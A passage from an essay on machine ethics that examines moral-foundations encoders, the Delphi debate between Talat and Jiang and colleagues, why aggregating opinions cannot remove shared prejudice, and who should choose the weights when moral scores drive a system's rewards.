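### Keeping the categories open to change

Developers can reduce their dependence on one theory by using several. Fu and Rizoiu did this by adding scores for Curry's seven domains. But their system still reports only the ten moral elements, so it can receive a family score for the sentence about the brother and label the sentence betrayal. To report family as a category, the system would need an output for it and labels to train that output.

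Labels are easier to revise if annotators start with narrow ones, because researchers can later combine equality and proportionality into fairness, whereas dividing an old fairness label requires reading the texts again. However, each narrow label has fewer examples, and annotators will probably agree on them less often. Prompting a large model makes relabelling cheaper. Chen and colleagues hope such tools will let researchers compare more theories, including those with little annotated data, although people would still have to check a sample of the results.

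Annotators could also have the option "moral, but none of these". If they chose it for 2% of moral texts about policing and 15% of those about land rights, the difference would suggest that the theory is missing a category, and that the land rights texts are the place to look for it. Without that option, annotators would label the same texts as fairness, loyalty or non-moral, and the gap would be hard to notice.

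A developer could also train ten of the embedding's coordinates on the moral elements and leave the rest unassigned, to learn from general similarity between sentences. The two sentences about the deserter could then share a high score for betrayal and still differ on the unassigned coordinates. If those coordinates clearly improved predictions of people's moral verdicts on sentences about the same topic, the ten elements would be leaving something out. The topic would need to be held constant because the coordinates might otherwise improve predictions only by recording it.

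## From describing moral judgement to prescribing it

If psychologists agreed on a complete list of moral concerns, researchers could use it to predict that one reader of the refugee sentence will think of fairness and another of loyalty, but not to determine which reader is right.

Fraser and colleagues separate descriptive theories, such as Moral Foundations Theory, from normative ones, which say how people ought to act. Their two main examples of normative theories are utilitarianism, which holds that the right action is the one that produces the most good, and deontology, which holds that some actions are wrong whatever their consequences. Delphi rated running over one person to save four as more acceptable than running over four to save one. A utilitarian and a deontologist would agree with that ranking but disagree about whether running over the one person is acceptable at all, which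 the ranking doesn't settle.

### The missing premise

Homophobia was widely accepted in the United States in the twentieth century, as Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Word on Machine Ethics*. Imagine that annotators in 1955 had read the sentence "The two men have lived together as a couple for years" and that most of them had chosen the label "degradation". An encoder trained on such labels would place the sentence among other violations of purity, and it would be accurate, because that is how those annotators judged. Someone might then argue as follows:

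1. Most people in this society judge it impure for two men to live as a couple.
2. Whatever most people in a society judge impure is wrong.
3. Therefore, it is wrong for two men to live as a couple.

An accurate encoder and a good survey could support the first premise. The conclusion also depends on the second premise, which nobody can establish by measuring opinion. Even if a survey found that most people agreed with it, that would only be another fact about what people believe.

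The second premise is hard to accept once someone states it openly. It implies that the couple were doing wrong in 1955 and stopped doing wrong when enough of their neighbours changed their minds. It also implies that everyone who campaigned for that change was mistaken until the campaign succeeded.

A weaker and more plausible premise is that a widely shared judgement is some evidence of what is right, but the strength of that evidence depends on what causes the judgement. Jiang and colleagues note that hostility to minorities often stems from moral disgust, and Graham and colleagues trace disgust to the avoidance of disease. If people feel disgust at unfamiliar groups whether or not those groups harm anyone, their agreement is weak evidence that the groups have done wrong.

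The same gap exists for the other foundations. The fact that most people condemn cruelty doesn't by itself show that cruelty is wrong. The gap is easy to overlook here because nearly everyone already accepts the missing premise that causing needless suffering is bad.

### Two traditions in machine ethics

Researchers in machine ethics try to give computers some capacity to make moral decisions. *Machine morality* (Wallach, Allen and Smit, 2008) divides their methods into top-down and bottom-up approaches. In a top-down approach, designers have the machine apply a moral theory or a set of rules. In a bottom-up approach, the machine learns from examples or rewards. Skills4Good AI's *Teaching Morality to AI Machines* quotes Wallach and Allen's suggestion that childhood development is one model for the bottom-up approach.

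For the top-down approach, designers mostly had normative theories in mind. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, ask whether a computer could implement utilitarianism, Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative or Aristotle's virtues. A psychological theory doesn't fit neatly into this scheme, because the scheme combines the question of whether designers choose the categories in advance with the separate question of whether the system describes how people judge or prescribes what to do.

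| | Describes how people judge | Directs what to do |
|---|---|---|
| **Designers choose the categories** | An encoder trained on moral foundations | A robot that applies utilitarianism |
| **The system learns from examples or rewards** | Delphi, according to its developers | A robot rewarded for helpful behaviour |

An encoder like the one Park and colleagues trained is therefore top-down in its categories and descriptive in its content. Moral Foundations Theory can predict that some people will give more weight to fairness and others to loyalty, but it has no procedure for deciding between the two. Readers used to top-down machine ethics may miss this, because they expect a theory to resolve conflicts, as utilitarianism does when it compares the refugees' welfare with everyone else's.

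### What Delphi's answers meant

Delphi's developers described it as a model of descriptive ethics, trained on judgements that they released without necessarily endorsing. In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) object that a system which returns moral verdicts can't be merely descriptive. They accept that a collection of judgements could help researchers describe a population's views. But Delphi answers "It's wrong" about new situations, and calling something wrong means saying how people ought to act.

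Talat and colleagues also object that when such a system combines many people's judgements into one verdict, it implicitly treats the prevailing view as the correct one. They compare this with a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox. The average guess was very close to the truth, but an ox's weight can be checked on a scale, and they argue that morality has no such test. They point out that in some parts of Europe, most people hold prejudiced views of the Roma. A model trained on judgements from those places could learn the prejudice and return it as a moral verdict.

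Jiang and colleagues reply in a later version of *Can Machines Learn Morality?* that people can report common moral beliefs without endorsing them. The social scientists who run the World Values Survey have asked thousands of people about their moral views since 1981, but they don't tell anyone to adopt the most popular answers. Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi's answers can be read the same way. They write that claiming everyone should follow those answers "requires additional arguments", which they neither offer nor endorse.

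However, Delphi's answers take the form that its developers themselves define as prescriptive. Their example of a descriptive statement is "people think abandoning babies is bad", and their example of a prescriptive one is "abandoning babies is bad". The World Values Survey also reports who was surveyed and breaks its results down by country, whereas Delphi gave a single answer without indicating how many people would disagree. An answer such as "about 80% of American crowdworkers would call this wrong" would have fitted the developers' description much better.

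Rewording wouldn't remove every influence on what people think is right. Jiang and colleagues mention that people are more likely to say an action should be avoided if they believe most others try to avoid it. Opinion surveys can influence people in the same way, and few people think that is a reason not to conduct them. Talat and colleagues are right about the verdicts Delphi gave, but their argument is weaker against a system that reports a range of opinion and identifies whose opinion it is.

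A single verdict also doesn't show what kind of judgement it is. Delphi's output for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "It's bad", but Talat and colleagues point out that doing so is unhealthy rather than immoral. A model with separate moral categories and a non-moral label could at least make that distinction.

### Why more opinions don't remove a shared mistake

Jiang and colleagues are more hopeful than Talat and colleagues about combining judgements. They don't take a side on whether there are objective moral truths. If there are, they suggest, the average of many judgements might approach them, as the average of many guesses approaches the number of marbles in a jar. If there are none, people could still construct a morality from common judgements.

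The comparison with marbles works only if people's errors are mostly independent. Suppose $n$ people guess a quantity, their separate errors have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and they all share a further error of $b$. The expected squared error of their average is

$$b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

If 100 people guess an ox's weight with independent errors of about 50 kg and no shared error, their average guess will typically be off by about 5 kg. If everyone also overestimates by 40 kg, the average will be off by about 40 kg, and asking a million people won't correct that. Similarly, adding more annotators won't remove a prejudice from a moral dataset if most of them share it.

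In *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023) criticize purely bottom-up systems as conservative because they can't correct common morality when it is wrong. Measuring accuracy against a dataset's labels, as is usual, can even penalize a correction. If 10% of the labels are morally mistaken, a model that gets every moral question right scores 90%, while one that reproduces every label scores 100%.

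Jiang and colleagues accept that crowdworkers' shared prejudices will carry over into a model. They take their remedy from Rawls, who in 1951 proposed looking for patterns in many people's moral judgements. In 1971, he added that ethics must "work from both ends", a process philosophers call reflective equilibrium. People should use principles of justice to correct common judgements, and should sometimes revise the principles to fit judgements they hold firmly.

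Talat and colleagues also object that conflicting judgements can't form a consistent moral system. Jiang and colleagues reply that Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium starts with inconsistent judgements and works towards consistent principles. That is a good defence of collecting diverse opinions, but Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi doesn't resolve inconsistencies in this way.

The researchers tested whether Delphi denied people human rights, and counted any denial as an error, whatever Delphi's annotators believed. The error rate fell to 0.2% when the claims said that groups *should have* a right, not that they *have* it. But the researchers could call the remaining denials errors only because they had started from a moral standard that didn't come from the training data.

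### Predicting a verdict and reasoning towards one

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) argue that predicting people's moral judgements is a different skill from sound moral reasoning. They offer an analogy from mathematics. Many people believe that division always makes a number smaller, so a system that perfectly predicted their answers would wrongly put 6 divided by ½ at less than 6.

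The researchers divide moral reasoning into five tasks: identifying the morally relevant features of a situation, deciding how important each one is, explaining why it matters, reaching an overall judgement, and noticing what further information would help. In their first experiment, 590 people compared pairs of answers to 12 scenarios from earlier research. The answers came from six language models and members of the public. None of the models did significantly worse than the public on any task, even though the researchers had picked the best human answer to each scenario.

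For the second experiment, Kilov and colleagues wrote new scenarios that mixed the relevant features with irrelevant details. Several models were now significantly worse than people at identifying the relevant features. The researchers conclude that standard scenarios make the task much easier for models, because the writers have already left out most irrelevant details. Newer models may well do better than those tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the criticism of standard scenarios would still apply.

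It also applies to moral encoders. At best, an encoder does part of the first task by identifying which concerns a text appeals to. The tweets it is trained on also tend to use overt moral vocabulary, and it is easier to find "betrayal" in an angry tweet about traitors than to notice a broken promise in a long account of a family dinner.

The comparison with mathematics is imperfect because a mathematician can prove that an answer is wrong even if everyone believes it, whereas Kilov and colleagues measured moral skill by asking people which answers they preferred. Their method examines reasoning in more detail than a test of verdicts does, but it still relies on human opinion. Some failures can be detected without a moral standard, though. Kilov and colleagues cite research in which rewording a scenario without changing its moral content reversed models' verdicts, which makes those models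 unreliable on any theory of ethics.

### When a profile becomes a decision

Defenders of encoders with several moral categories can say that most of these objections don't apply to such models. An encoder of this kind might score a speech as appealing strongly to loyalty and weakly to care, but the scores wouldn't measure whether the speaker is right. A historian could use the 1955 encoder to study how newspapers wrote about gay couples, and its purity scores would be useful as evidence of prejudice rather than as judgements of the couples. The choice of categories would still affect what the historian could find.

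The defence is weaker when another system acts on the scores. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, the paper that introduced ETHICS, suggests that predicting moral judgements could help developers steer chatbots or restrain systems that learn from rewards. Researchers have already used Delphi for the second purpose, guiding software agents in text-based games towards social norms. In these games, Delphi's output changes what the agent learns to do and nobody reads it as a report on public opinion, so the comparison with the World Values Survey no longer holds.

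To turn several scores into one reward, someone has to choose weights. A simple rule is

$$r=\sum_k w_k s_k$$

where $s_k$ is the score for concern $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to report a brother who cheats on his taxes. One possible reply advises reporting him and scores 0.8 for fairness and 0.1 for loyalty. Another advises silence and scores 0.1 for fairness and 0.8 for loyalty. If fairness has a weight of 0.6 and loyalty 0.4, the first reply earns a reward of 0.52 and the second 0.38. Swapping the weights swaps the rewards, and training then pushes the chatbot towards the opposite advice. The encoder's scores are the same in both cases, so the moral choice lies entirely in the weights.

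Equal weights aren't neutral either. If each of the five foundations has a weight of 0.2, the three binding foundations (loyalty, authority and purity) make up 60% of the total. If the developer then splits fairness into equality and proportionality and weights all six categories equally, the binding foundations' share falls to 50%, although nobody's view of them has changed.

The developer's hardest choice is how much weight to give purity. If the weight is positive, a filter based on the 1955 labels would penalise a kind description of the two men's life together. A weight of zero would prevent this, but choosing it means taking the moral view that purity should never count, which many religious people would reject. The developer can't learn the right weight from an encoder, however accurately it recognises appeals to purity.

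### Who may choose the weights

Allen and colleagues wrote in 2006 that designers should consider "whose values, or what values, they implement". One answer is to rely on experts. Takeshita and colleagues trained separate models on utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics (which focuses on a person's character), then combined their ratings of each option $a$:

$$\text{score}(a)=\sum_i C(T_i)\,\frac{v_i(a)}{\sigma_i}$$

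Here $v_i(a)$ is the rating from theory $T_i$, and $\sigma_i$ is the spread of that theory's ratings over the available options. Dividing by the spread stops a theory from dominating just because its numbers are larger. The weight $C(T_i)$ is someone's confidence that the theory is correct. Takeshita and colleagues weighted all three theories equally, partly because a survey of philosophers found similar support for each: 32% for consequentialism (the family of theories that includes utilitarianism), 31% for deontology and 37% for virtue ethics.

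With only two options, this method reduces to a vote. If a theory rates one option above the other, dividing by the spread puts the two ratings the same distance apart, however large the original gap was. Any two theories that agree will then outvote the third, whether the weights are equal or match the survey.

The survey is also another measurement of opinion. Philosophers have studied the arguments, which is a reason to take their views seriously, but we would still need an argument that the level of support for a theory among philosophers should determine what a machine does. The method also doesn't transfer easily to moral foundations. A weight of 0.3 on utilitarianism can mean 30% confidence that it is the correct theory of ethics, but loyalty isn't a complete theory that could be correct in this sense, so the same weight on loyalty can only mean that loyalty ought to matter that much.

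The people affected by a system's decisions have a stronger claim to set its weights. Someone who filters only their own news feed can reasonably choose all the weights, since the result affects hardly anyone else. A platform that removes posts for millions of people can't justify its weights in the same way, because the people who wrote those posts never agreed to them. Talat and colleagues argue that moral views improve through open disagreement, and they call a system that turns majority opinion into verdicts "populism without democracy", since it gives people no chance to debate the result. They add that people need to know which norms a system applies and be able to contest them.

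A built-in theory helps with the first of these. If a platform publishes its categories and weights, a user whose post is removed can object that purity counts for too much. Someone with the same complaint about Delphi would have had to look for the cause among 1.7 million judgements. But publishing the weights doesn't let users change them. For that, the platform would need an appeals process and a way for users to influence the weights.

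Letting users vote would still leave the two men unprotected if most voters wanted purity to count heavily. A platform could prevent this by setting limits that no vote can override, such as equal treatment under the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the declaration excludes some people's opinions, such as support for slavery. The reason to exclude that opinion is that slavery is wrong, which would be just as strong a reason in a society where most people approved of slavery.
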